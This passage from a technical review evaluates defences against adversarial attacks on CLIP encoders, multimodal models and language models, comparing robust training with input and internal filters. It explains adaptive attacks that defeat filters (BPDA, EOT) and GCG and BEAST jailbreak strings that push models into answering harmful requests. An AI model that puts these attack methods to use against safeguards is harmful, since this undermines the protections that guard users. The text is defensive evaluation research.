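| CLIP | 69.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA | 49.6% | 48.4% | 48.2% |
| FARE | 56.2% | 53.7% | 52.8% |
| R-Adapt, no training | 66.2% | 39.2% | 48.4% |
| R-Adapt+ | 67.0% | 53.5% | 57.2% |

If these figures hold, R-Adapt+ recovers most of the clean accuracy that FARE loses and is at least as robust. There are several reasons to doubt the robust figures:

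- APGD is normally the stronger attack, and it was slightly stronger against FARE. Against the untrained version of R-Adapt it did nine points less damage than PGD, which suggests that the defence interferes with the attack's search.
- FARE lost only 3.4 points at 4/255 here, but 36.7 in the July trial, although ten of the eleven data sets in July also appear here. The two FARE encoders trained on different images, which seems unlikely to explain so large a gap.
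- Another attack, FAB, left undefended CLIP with 27.7% accuracy at both 2/255 and 4/255, while APGD left it with none. FAB evidently wasn't working well.
- With longer training, R-Adapt+ had a robust accuracy of 89.5% on Caltech-256, higher than the 88.1% that undefended CLIP reaches on clean images.

Nie and colleagues do not describe an attack designed against the blur and the fixed array. The blur alone gave 57.5% robust accuracy on Caltech-256, but an attacker who knows about it can put the perturbation into the coarse patterns that pass through. If the cutoff of 40 is measured in cycles across the image, about 5,000 frequency components per colour channel survive mostly intact. The attacker could then change about 15,000 numbers across the three channels, roughly five times as many as in a CIFAR-10 image.

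The method did help LLaVA against an attack with a budget of 16/255 that was designed to make it misidentify one object. The share of LLaVA's captions that named the original object rose from 21.3% without the defence to 85.3% with it, when the array was trained at the same budget. For Qwen3-VL, which doesn't use CLIP's encoder, the share rose from 28.7% to as much as 76.7%. Even if these gains hold against a better attack, R-Adapt can only keep some fragile features from reaching the later layers. The weights of those layers are unchanged, so they would respond to such features as before.

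### Training the multimodal model end to end

The June 2026 study *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* dropped the requirement that a robust encoder stay close to CLIP. It used encoders that other researchers had trained adversarially and ran LLaVA's usual two training stages with each. The first stage trains only the projection, and the second trains the projection and the language model to follow instructions about images.

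In some runs, the researchers added adversarial training to the second stage, using the whole-model loss with three PGD steps at 4/255. They kept the encoder frozen and updated the language model with LoRA. The main robust encoder, AdvXLCLIP-L, is the same size as CLIP's and was adversarially trained on a very large set of captioned web images. The attack in the table is an ensemble at 8/255 that tries to disrupt several correct answers and attacks the hardest images again at higher numerical precision. The averages cover two captioning sets and four question sets, with 500 images from each.

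| Encoder | Adversarial second stage | Captions, clean | Captions, attacked | Answers, clean | Answers, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | No | 100.3 | 1.1 | 54.6% | 0% |
| CLIP | Yes | 54.8 | about 1 | 36.6% | about 0% |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | No | 96.1 | 41.6 | 51.9% | 25.9% |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | Yes | 92.1 | 43.5 | 49.4% | 30.2% |

With ordinary CLIP, adversarial training greatly reduced performance on clean inputs and did not improve robustness. Under a weaker attack at 4/255, the captioning score fell from 9.6 to 3.3. With the robust encoder, adversarial training added 1.9 CIDEr points on captioning and 4.3 percentage points on question answering.

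These gains are specific to the strongest test. Under single APGD at 8/255, captions improved by 1.2 points and answers by 1.5. At 4/255, captions got slightly worse and answers didn't change. Most of the caption gain also came from COCO, where the score rose by 3.0, compared with 0.8 on the other set. Using AdvXLCLIP-L instead of a FARE encoder raised the attacked scores by 28.5 CIDEr points for captions and 11.7 percentage points for answers, so nearly all the benefit came from the encoder's earlier training.

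The drop in captioning scores on clean inputs may also be larger than reported. The reported average falls from 96.1 to 92.1, but the separate scores in the study's appendix, 112.8 and 64.8, average 88.8 rather than 92.1, which would make the drop 7.3 points. The other averages in this row match their separate scores, so one of the clean figures is probably a misprint.

The encoder stayed frozen, so the added training couldn't change which image features it responds to, only how the later layers use its output. The language model may have learned to rely less on the picture and more on the question, which would raise accuracy under attack and lower it on clean images. Results on POPE, which asks whether objects are present in a picture, give some evidence against this. The score on unaltered images rose from 83.4 to 84.8 with the added training, and a model that ignored pictures should have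 done worse.

### Why the standard model got worse

The researchers' explanation is that CLIP's features are so fragile that adversarial training destabilises the connection between image and language, so the training needs a robust encoder to begin with. Their measurements support the claim that the features are fragile. After the projection, the average cosine similarity between the vectors of a clean image and its attacked version was 0.53 for CLIP and about 0.95 for the robust model with adversarial training.

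The frozen encoder suggests a more specific mechanism. Suppose an attacker can alter a photograph of a bus so that the encoder produces nearly the same vectors as it does for a photograph of a kitchen. The language model is then trained to answer "bus" in one example and "kitchen" in another, from similar vectors. The later layers cannot get both right, so the best response is to rely less on the picture and give common answers. Captions for unaltered images should then get worse too, as they did.

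The experiment shows that a language model can't learn to repair the output of a fragile encoder, which is a narrower conclusion than the one the researchers draw. The encoder most needed to change but was frozen, so the experiment leaves open whether adversarial training of a complete standard model would fail. The study cites concurrent work that also found failure with a non-robust CLIP encoder, which makes the result more credible but doesn't establish the cause.

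The direct test would be to unfreeze CLIP and train it on the same loss, but one result suggests that this might not work well either. When the researchers unfroze the robust encoder during adversarial training, its captioning score under the ensemble attack fell from 43.5 to 35.1. Three PGD steps through a whole multimodal model may be too weak an attack to teach an encoder robustness, or even to preserve it. The reported runs cover only the two extremes of encoder robustness, so a second test would start from encoders in between, such as FARE trained at 2/255 and 4/255. If fragility is the cause, the benefit of adversarial training should rise gradually with the encoder's robustness.

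With the robust encoder frozen, training with five PGD steps gave 42.7 for captions and 29.8% for answers, slightly below the results with three steps. Adding more attack steps therefore doesn't seem to be a simple remedy.

### What scale and data change

The June study's comparison of encoders is the best evidence here on the cost in clean accuracy. All the models in this table had LLaVA's ordinary training, and the attack is again the ensemble at 8/255:

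| Encoder | Images used in adversarial training | Captions, clean | Captions, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 54.3 | 7.3 |
| FARE | ImageNet, starting from CLIP | 87.6 | 13.0 |
| AdvXL-H | Captioned web images, then ImageNet | 82.9 | 32.9 |
| AdvXL-G | Captioned web images, then ImageNet | 85.7 | 34.4 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | Captioned web images | 96.1 | 41.6 |
| AdvXLCLIP-H | Captioned web images | 100.0 | 44.2 |

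The largest of these encoders, AdvXL-G, does worse than the much smaller AdvXLCLIP-L on both measures. According to the study, the AdvXLCLIP encoders are versions of AdvXL without the final training on ImageNet. Of the two H models, the one with that final training scored 17 points lower on clean captions and 11 points lower under attack. More adversarial training can therefore make a model less robust on a new task if the training images or labels are too narrow. Nie and colleagues saw something similar with flower images, where FARE's later layers made results worse.

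Larger models do a little better when the training data are the same. The H version of AdvXLCLIP scored about four points higher than the smaller L version on clean captions and about three points higher under attack. For R-Adapt+, which trains only a small array, more data soon stopped helping. Using 10,000 images instead of 2,000 raised robust accuracy by 0.8 points on Caltech-256 but lowered it by 2.3 points on EuroSAT.

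The researchers conclude that training on images with text is the critical factor and that scale alone isn't enough. Their evidence about scale comes from ViT-B/16, which is small, was trained on far fewer images, and had no captions. Separating these factors would require a large encoder adversarially trained on web images without captions.

AdvXLCLIP-H nearly matched ordinary CLIP at captioning clean images (100.0 to 100.3) and answering questions about text in them (42.3% to 42.9%). FARE scored only 31.0% on those questions. Much of the performance lost on clean images in the encoder trials may therefore come from brief fine-tuning on limited data rather than an unavoidable conflict between robustness and accuracy. But AdvXLCLIP-H is larger than CLIP and was trained on different images, which could hide a real loss from robust training. Comparing it with an encoder of the same size that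 had ordinary training on the same images would measure that loss.

AdvXLCLIP-H, the best of these models, still loses more than half of its captioning score under the ensemble attack. The robust models resisted targeted attacks of 10,000 steps, which succeeded almost every time on CLIP and most of the time on FARE at 8/255. They also performed about as well against other families of attack as against APGD, so their robustness doesn't seem to depend on one method failing to follow the gradient. Repeating the relabelling experiment on a hardened encoder would test more directly whether it still relies on non-robust features, but none of the trials did this.

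### Perturbed vectors inside a language model

Adversarial training on real text needs a slow token search. Training against soft-token attacks, which change the token embeddings directly, or against similar changes to the activations of a later layer avoids it:

minimise over θ the average of [ the maximum over ‖r‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, h + r, y) ]

When h is a hidden layer, researchers call this latent adversarial training. It differs from sharpness-aware training, which perturbs the weights.

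A rough calculation shows why training against small continuous changes to embeddings might protect against whole-token changes. Suppose embeddings have 4,096 dimensions and replacement tokens lie in random directions from the current token, all at distance 1. The best of 50,000 replacements would then have a cosine of only about 0.07 with the most harmful direction. To a first approximation, a change of length 0.07 in that direction would raise the loss as much as the best single replacement. Real embeddings aren't random and the loss isn't linear over such distances, so the calculation is a reason to try the method but doesn't guarantee that it works.

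Protection against other attacks depends on which changes to the input are small at the perturbed layer. Rewording a request replaces most of its tokens, so the embeddings change a lot, but the activations of a later layer may change much less if that layer represents the meaning. This is a reason to perturb hidden layers. However, perturbing them can also produce activations that no text produces, and training the model to resist these may reduce its accuracy. Training on real strings has a different weakness. Howe and colleagues found that the protection can depend on where the string appears in the text.

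The cost in helpfulness can easily be missed. If the correct answer y is a refusal for every attacked example, a model that refuses everything reaches a perfect score. Trainers therefore need a second term that rewards useful answers to ordinary requests:

L(refusal, harmful request with r) + λ · L(useful answer, ordinary request)

Raising λ shifts the balance from refusal towards helpfulness. An attack success rate means little without the same model's refusal rate on harmless requests and its accuracy on ordinary tasks.

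The June experiment tested the same idea in a limited way. The language model trained on continuous vectors that an attacker had altered, but only through the image. With a robust encoder, this training lowered clean accuracy on questions by 2.4 percentage points and raised accuracy under the strongest attack by 4.3. With ordinary CLIP, where the vectors could move much further, clean accuracy fell by 18 points and robustness did not improve. The size of the permitted change may matter just as much when the attacker alters text embeddings directly.

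The study also paired altered images with harmful written requests. The robust models produced much less toxic text than the standard model, although their training hadn't included such requests. The protection therefore extended to attacks with a new goal, but these attacks still used small changes to an image. The result doesn't show how the models would respond to an adversarial string or a reworded request.

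## Trials of filtering, at the input and inside the model

An input filter acts on the image or text before the model receives it, and an internal filter changes or screens the activations of a layer. Unlike robust training, both leave the model's weights unchanged. Developers can add either one to a finished model, which makes filters much easier to adopt.

### Compressing, randomising and rebuilding the input

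The simplest image filter is JPEG compression. It describes each small block of an image as a sum of coarse and fine patterns, then rounds the strength of each pattern. Faint, fine patterns, which make up much of a typical perturbation, often round to zero. Other filters add random noise or crop and resize the image slightly. Purification adds noise and then uses an image generator, often a diffusion model, to rebuild a clean picture.

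For text, SmoothLLM makes random character changes to several copies of a prompt and combines the answers. SemanticSmooth paraphrases or summarizes the copies instead. Either method may stop an adversarial string from working if the string depends on exact tokens.

Xu, Luo and Liu (2026), in *PDA*, defended against attacks on images by rewording the question and leaving the attacked image unchanged. A language model writes five paraphrases and splits each into three simpler questions, and the method combines the 15 answers. They compared it with image filters and hardened encoders on LLaVA-1.5-7B, using PGD attacks at 2/255. They tested everyday questions from VQA-v2 and object recognition in generated pictures.

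| Defence | Questions, clean | Questions, attacked | Objects, clean | Objects, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.2% | 44.5% | 62.5% | 24.8% |
| JPEG | – | 68% | – | 51% |
| Random transformation | – | 70% | – | 55% |
| PDA | 87.1% | 75.4% | 75.8% | 57.0% |
| Random transformation and PDA | – | 80% | – | 67% |
| TeCoA encoder | 78.7% | 68.9% | 61.3% | 56.9% |
| FARE encoder | 82.8% | 70.3% | 64.0% | 51.1% |

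(The comparison with image filters gives only scores under attack.)

JPEG compression does about as well here as the hardened encoders, but the attack seems weak because the undefended model still answered 39% of the questions correctly at 8/255. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (June 2026) reduced the same kind of model's accuracy on VQA-v2 to zero at that budget. PDA also raised the score for objects by 13 points on clean inputs, so part of its gain under attack probably comes from asking better questions.

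### Attacks that know the filter

A standard attack follows the gradient of the model alone. If a filter then alters the image, the attack may fail only because the attacker aimed it at a different system. An adaptive attack treats the filter T and the model f as one function and maximises

L( f(T(x + δ)), y )

Some filters make it hard for an attacker to compute a useful gradient. JPEG compression, for example, rounds values, so a tiny change to a colour value usually changes nothing in the output, and the gradient is zero. The attacker can run the real compression but compute the gradient as if the output equalled the input, which is roughly true of a compressed photograph. Researchers call this method the backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA).

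With a random filter, the gradient differs every time. The attacker can then average over many random draws r:

maximise over δ the average over r of L( f(x + δ + r), y )

This is called expectation over transformation (EOT), and its cost rises in proportion to the number of draws.

Work in 2018 on obfuscated gradients used these techniques to break several published defences that had only hidden the gradient from standard attacks. According to *Keep It Real* (2025), defences that haven't been tested against strong, tailored attacks often appear more robust than they are, and recent re-tests of published defences continue to find this.

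*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested how an attacker's knowledge of the filter affects the accuracy of AI agents that read screenshots of web-shop pages. The perturbations were visible. When the attacker knew the filter, accuracy fell from 40.0% to 8.3% with JPEG and from 39.6% to 12.1% with random noise. The sample was small, but the confidence intervals don't overlap. The attack on the noise filter averaged over only two draws per step.

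Purification is harder to test because the gradient has to pass through many steps of a generator, which takes a lot of memory. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) offers a way to compute this gradient exactly, and notes that purification defences are particularly vulnerable once attackers have accurate gradients. Attackers may not need to optimise against the exact purifier in use. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026), perturbations of 4/255 optimised against one purifier still worked after a different purifier had visibly altered the image.

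Adaptive attacks can be too weak. When Xu and colleagues used EOT against PDA, averaging over paraphrases reduced its accuracy on questions from 75% to 72%, and averaging over the simpler questions reduced it to 70%. Averaging over both reduced it only to 74%. An attacker who accounts for both sources of randomness should do at least as well as one who accounts for only one, so the search probably missed stronger perturbations.

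One random filter comes with a proof. Randomised smoothing runs a classifier on many copies of an image, each with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, and returns the most common answer. If the classifier gives that answer with probability p, no perturbation with an L2 length below

σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the result, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, the guaranteed length is about 0.32. Changing every value of a 224-by-224-pixel image by 8/255 gives a length of about 12, so the guarantee covers only a small part of the usual budget. Most of this work also concerns classification, not written answers.

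### Random noise in a standard multimodal model

The June study added Gaussian or uniform noise to each image before it reached LLaVA's ordinary CLIP encoder. The ensemble attack leaves this model with scores near zero at 8/255. Adding noise raised performance under the attack to a level the researchers call comparable with robust models, but those models vary widely. Captioning scores for models with hardened CLIP-style encoders ranged from about 11 to 44 under the same attack. The noise hardly changed performance on clean images.

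The researchers present the noise as a practical defence in a "black-box" setting, but their attacker has access to the model's weights and gradients. The attacker lacks only knowledge of what happens to the image at run time, so the setting is closer to what NIST calls grey-box.

They also ran an EOT attack that averaged over noise covering the range in use, and most of the improvement remained. Yet they warn that the result doesn't extend to fully white-box adaptive attackers. The result and the warning are hard to reconcile, because no attacker can predict fresh noise, and one who averages over the right range already knows nearly everything else. A stronger attacker could still use more draws, more steps or a better loss, and the web-shop result is a good reason to take the warning seriously.

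Noise can help only when an attack depends on a precise arrangement of pixel values that random changes break up. In the earlier linear example, random changes mostly cancelled out, so noise would have almost no effect on that attack.

CLIP seems to be such a case. Noise moved the vectors of attacked images much further than those of clean images, and mostly back towards their positions before the attack. In the standard model, the average cosine similarity between the vectors of attacked and clean images rose from 0.53 to 0.71, so much of the disturbance remained. In the adversarially trained model, the similarity was already high, and noise hardly changed it.

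By contrast, the small CIFAR-10 networks described earlier nearly always still assigned the target label to images altered by ordinary PGD after random transformations. Those networks had been trained with the same transformations, so an attack on them may have had to use patterns that survive such changes.

The researchers also tried changing the prompt, for example by warning the model that the image might be perturbed. This hardly helped the standard model under the ensemble attack, which is another reason to doubt that PDA's gains from rewording would persist under a stronger attack.

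### Corrections for CLIP at run time

Several recent defences use CLIP's response to noise to correct an image or its vector. *Beyond False Stability* (2026) explains that these defences rely on a systematic difference between clean and attacked images. Under very weak noise, an attacked image's vector moves unusually little. The June study found that it moves unusually far as the noise increases. Both could be true if the attack places the image in a small region where the vector barely changes, and the vector changes rapidly at the edges of that region.

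*CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (2025) introduced the test-time counterattack (TTC), which it calls the first defence of this kind for CLIP. With V for the encoder, the method looks for a second change d, for instance up to 4/255, that maximises

‖ V(x + d) − V(x) ‖

This pushes the image away from where the attacker left it. The change can be visible because only the model receives the result. *ReACT-CLIP* (2026) is a simple internal filter that corrects the encoder's output instead. It averages the vectors of several noisy copies and moves the original vector along the direction this average defines.

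The reported gains are large. *FPT-Noise* (2025) raised CLIP's average accuracy under AutoAttack from 0.07% to 56.86% and lowered its clean accuracy by only 1.1%. *Diversifying Counterattacks* (2025) compared its own method, DOC, with hardened encoders under ten steps of PGD at 4/255. These are its results for flowers and car models, two of its 16 data sets:

| Method | Flowers, clean | Flowers, attacked | Cars, clean | Cars, attacked |
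|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 65.4% | 0.0% | 52.1% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA | 27.8% | 3.9% | 15.2% | 0.5% |
| FARE | 41.0% | 0.6% | 32.1% | 0.0% |
| TTC | 63.2% | 13.8% | 41.5% | 12.7% |
| DOC | 64.5% | 28.0% | 48.5% | 24.6% |

(TeCoA and FARE are the versions with the larger training budget.)

The counterattacks beat the hardened encoders in every column. But the comparison is unfair if the attacks on TTC and DOC used only the gradient of undefended CLIP, because attacks on a hardened encoder use that encoder's own gradient. *ReACT-CLIP* states that its attacker creates the perturbation before the defence acts and doesn't observe the defence. Hardened encoders also probably do worst on these data sets, because distinguishing types of flowers or cars depends on fine detail.

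In *ATAC* (2025), the defence's accuracy under attack was often higher than its accuracy on clean images, and higher than CLIP's. The paper describes this as a warning sign. It shouldn't happen under a thorough attack, because the attacker could at least leave the image unchanged. The researchers suspect that an attack which only raises the loss on the true label moves the image's vector directly away from the right class. The perturbation would then show where the right class is, and the defence would reverse the movement. They expect the defence to do worse against attacks that depend less on the true label.

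Results also vary between data sets. *Backdoor as Probe* (2026) compared its own method with R-TPT, which adjusts CLIP's text prompt for each image. On ImageNet, robust accuracy was 60.7% with the study's method and 60.0% with R-TPT. On CIFAR-100, it was 28.6% with the study's method and 58.3% with R-TPT.

### Removing a direction from a layer

Internal filters can act much earlier than the encoder's output. A denoising layer smooths the activations, for instance by averaging those of similar parts of the image. Another approach is to find a direction along which attacks tend to move the activations and remove it. If v is that direction, with length 1, and h is the activation vector, the filter computes

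h′ = h − (h · v) v

The filter also removes part of any useful feature that is not at right angles to v. For example, a feature with a cosine of 0.623 to v keeps about 61% of its squared length.

That is the overlap between neighbours in the earlier example of seven classes in two dimensions. Suppose the filter removes the direction of class 1, and an ordinary input contains only class 2. Before filtering, the network reads 1 for class 2 and 0.62 for class 3. Afterwards it reads 0.61 for class 2 and 0.76 for class 3, so it wrongly picks class 3 even though no attacker is involved.

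That example is extreme because it has only two dimensions. In a layer with 1,000 dimensions, removing one direction reduces an unrelated feature's squared length by only 0.1% on average. Removing 164 such directions would reduce it by about 16%, so the choice of directions matters. *Your CLIP has 164 dimensions of noise* (2026) removed selected directions from the vectors of CLIP-style models without changing their accuracy on ImageNet. Removing the same number of random directions usually lowered accuracy, especially for CLIP ViT-L/14. Some directions are therefore unnecessary for ordinary images, but an attacker may not need them either.

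An attacker who knows v can also perturb the input in a direction other than v. If the most damaging direction has a cosine of c with v, then to a first approximation the filter leaves a share √(1 − c²) of the attack's effect. At c = 0.9, 44% remains, and a perturbation about 2.3 times as large would restore the full effect.

### Sparse autoencoders as filters

A sparse autoencoder describes a layer's activations with a limited set of features. A developer can use it to suppress chosen features, detect attacks, or replace the activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction.

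Suppressing features has worked against misleading words in pictures. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) selected 495 of 49,152 features to suppress. Accuracy on ImageNet fell by 0.7 points, and the method beat the best earlier defence on one of three test sets and was competitive on the other two. These attacks have no limit on how much they change the pixels, because the word is visible anyway. Written text is also a recognisable kind of content, so CLIP may well represent it with fairly separate features. *Detect and Suppress* (2026) applies a similar idea to robot-control models attacked with adversarial patches, which also cover part of a picture instead of changing all of it slightly.

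Filtering looks less promising against small perturbations. When Stevinson and colleagues replaced CLIP's activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of them, nearly all the attacks still succeeded. If an attack mainly uses features that the encoder needs for ordinary images, a filter that keeps those features won't remove the attack.

*Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) uses sparse autoencoder features only to detect attacked images, and reports strong results on new kinds of images and attacks. Detecting an attack doesn't recover the right answer, and when attacks are rare, most flagged images can be false alarms. Suppose one image in 1,000 is an attack, and a detector catches 95% of attacks but also flags 5% of ordinary images. About 2% of the flagged images would be attacks.

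The most extensive trial used language models. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders* inserted a reconstruction step into one layer of six models with 2 billion to 70 billion parameters. The attacker added a string to harmful requests to make the model answer them. For the GCG attack, with 20-token strings and 500 search steps, the median success rate fell from 55.0% to 19.05%. For the BEAST attack, it fell from 19.35% to 9.7%.

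The filter leaves the gradient available, and BEAST doesn't need one, so a hidden gradient isn't the only reason for the improvement. But the paper's text describes the main figures as results of attacks made directly on each model, including its filter, while a caption describes them as results of attacks transferred from the undefended models. If the caption is right, the figures are much weaker evidence about adaptive attacks.

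The researchers also increased GCG from 500 to 1,500 steps on two models. The extra steps didn't make strings built on the undefended models more effective against the filtered ones, and the researchers take this as a sign that a longer search doesn't easily bypass the filter. However, strings built on the filtered LLaMA model became far more effective against the undefended one, with success rising from 24% to 64%, so the search through the filter was evidently far from finished at 500 steps. The comparison omits the important test of whether those longer-searched strings also work better on the filtered model itself.

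The position of the filter matters too. On Gemma-2 9B, strings made on the undefended model succeeded against it 77.3% of the time. This table shows how often they still worked with the filter at different layers:

| Layer with the filter | Attack success |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.9% |
| 10 | 3.7% |
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 30 | 8.1% |
| 35 | 51.4% |

Keeping fewer features also helped. At layer 20, attacks succeeded 0.9% of the time with about 11 active features and 21.2% of the time with 310. However, with the filter at layer 5, the model answered 12.2% of harmful requests that had no adversarial string, apparently because the filter had removed some of what the model uses to refuse. For LLaMA with a filter at layer 27, the share was 23.9%. As in the projection example, a filter that drops most of a layer's features also drops useful ones. Refusal rates don't measure accuracy on ordinary tasks, so the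 filter could do more damage than these figures show.

The measured benefit also depended on which judge scored the answers. The filter lowered the average success rate of ready-made attack prompts from 23.2% to 16.0% according to one automatic judge, but only from 44.8% to 41.4% according to a second. Scores from a third showed no meaningful change.

The evidence for internal filters in complete multimodal models is weaker. The gains from R-Adapt, for example, were measured without an adaptive attack. A convincing trial would attack a complete multimodal model through the filter, using many steps and a stated limit on pixel changes. It would also report scores on unattacked inputs for tasks that need fine detail.

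### Filters and robust training

The evidence that robust training protects models is stronger than the evidence for filtering. The best hardened encoders in the June study kept a captioning score above 40 even when the attacker had full knowledge of the system. Most of the highest scores for filters come from tests in which the attacker didn't know the filter or didn't search thoroughly. A filter may still be useful if the attacker can't learn about it, but an attacker who can query the system repeatedly can keep the perturbations that survive filtering.

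Filters take little computation to set up. JPEG compression also takes almost no time to run, but other filters add computation to every query. In tests by Xu and colleagues, the full PDA method raised the time per image from 4.5 to 15.5 seconds, and the fastest version raised it to 5.5. The full method's extra 11 seconds add up to about 3,000 hours of computation over a million images. *Keep It Real* also lists heavy computation as a major drawback of purification with diffusion models. Adversarial training requires a lot of computation, but the developer does it only once, and the hardened encoder then runs as fast as an ordinary one of the same size. However, the hardened encoder remains less accurate on clean inputs.

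Filters also don't change what the model has learned, so it still responds to any fragile pattern that gets through. If the filter removes fragile features from every image, the filter and the model together might depend less on them. Clean accuracy should then fall on tasks that need fine detail, as it did for hardened encoders on satellite pictures. Noise hardly lowered LLaVA's clean scores, which suggests that the noise breaks up precise arrangements of pixels without removing much of the predictive detail.

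Purification could preserve the model's reliance on fragile features. A generator that rebuilds a picture of a dog will probably add fur texture that suits the visible shape. This replaces the attacker's texture with a plausible one, so the classifier can keep relying on texture.

Researchers could use the relabelling experiment to test whether a filter removes non-robust features. They would filter the fixed-target images, in which only the perturbation matches the label, and then train a new network on them. Without a filter, such a network reached 43.7% accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs. If the filter removes the non-robust features, accuracy should fall to the level of guessing or below, because the visible object is then the only signal and its label is wrong. If accuracy stays near 43.7%, the filter has let those features through.
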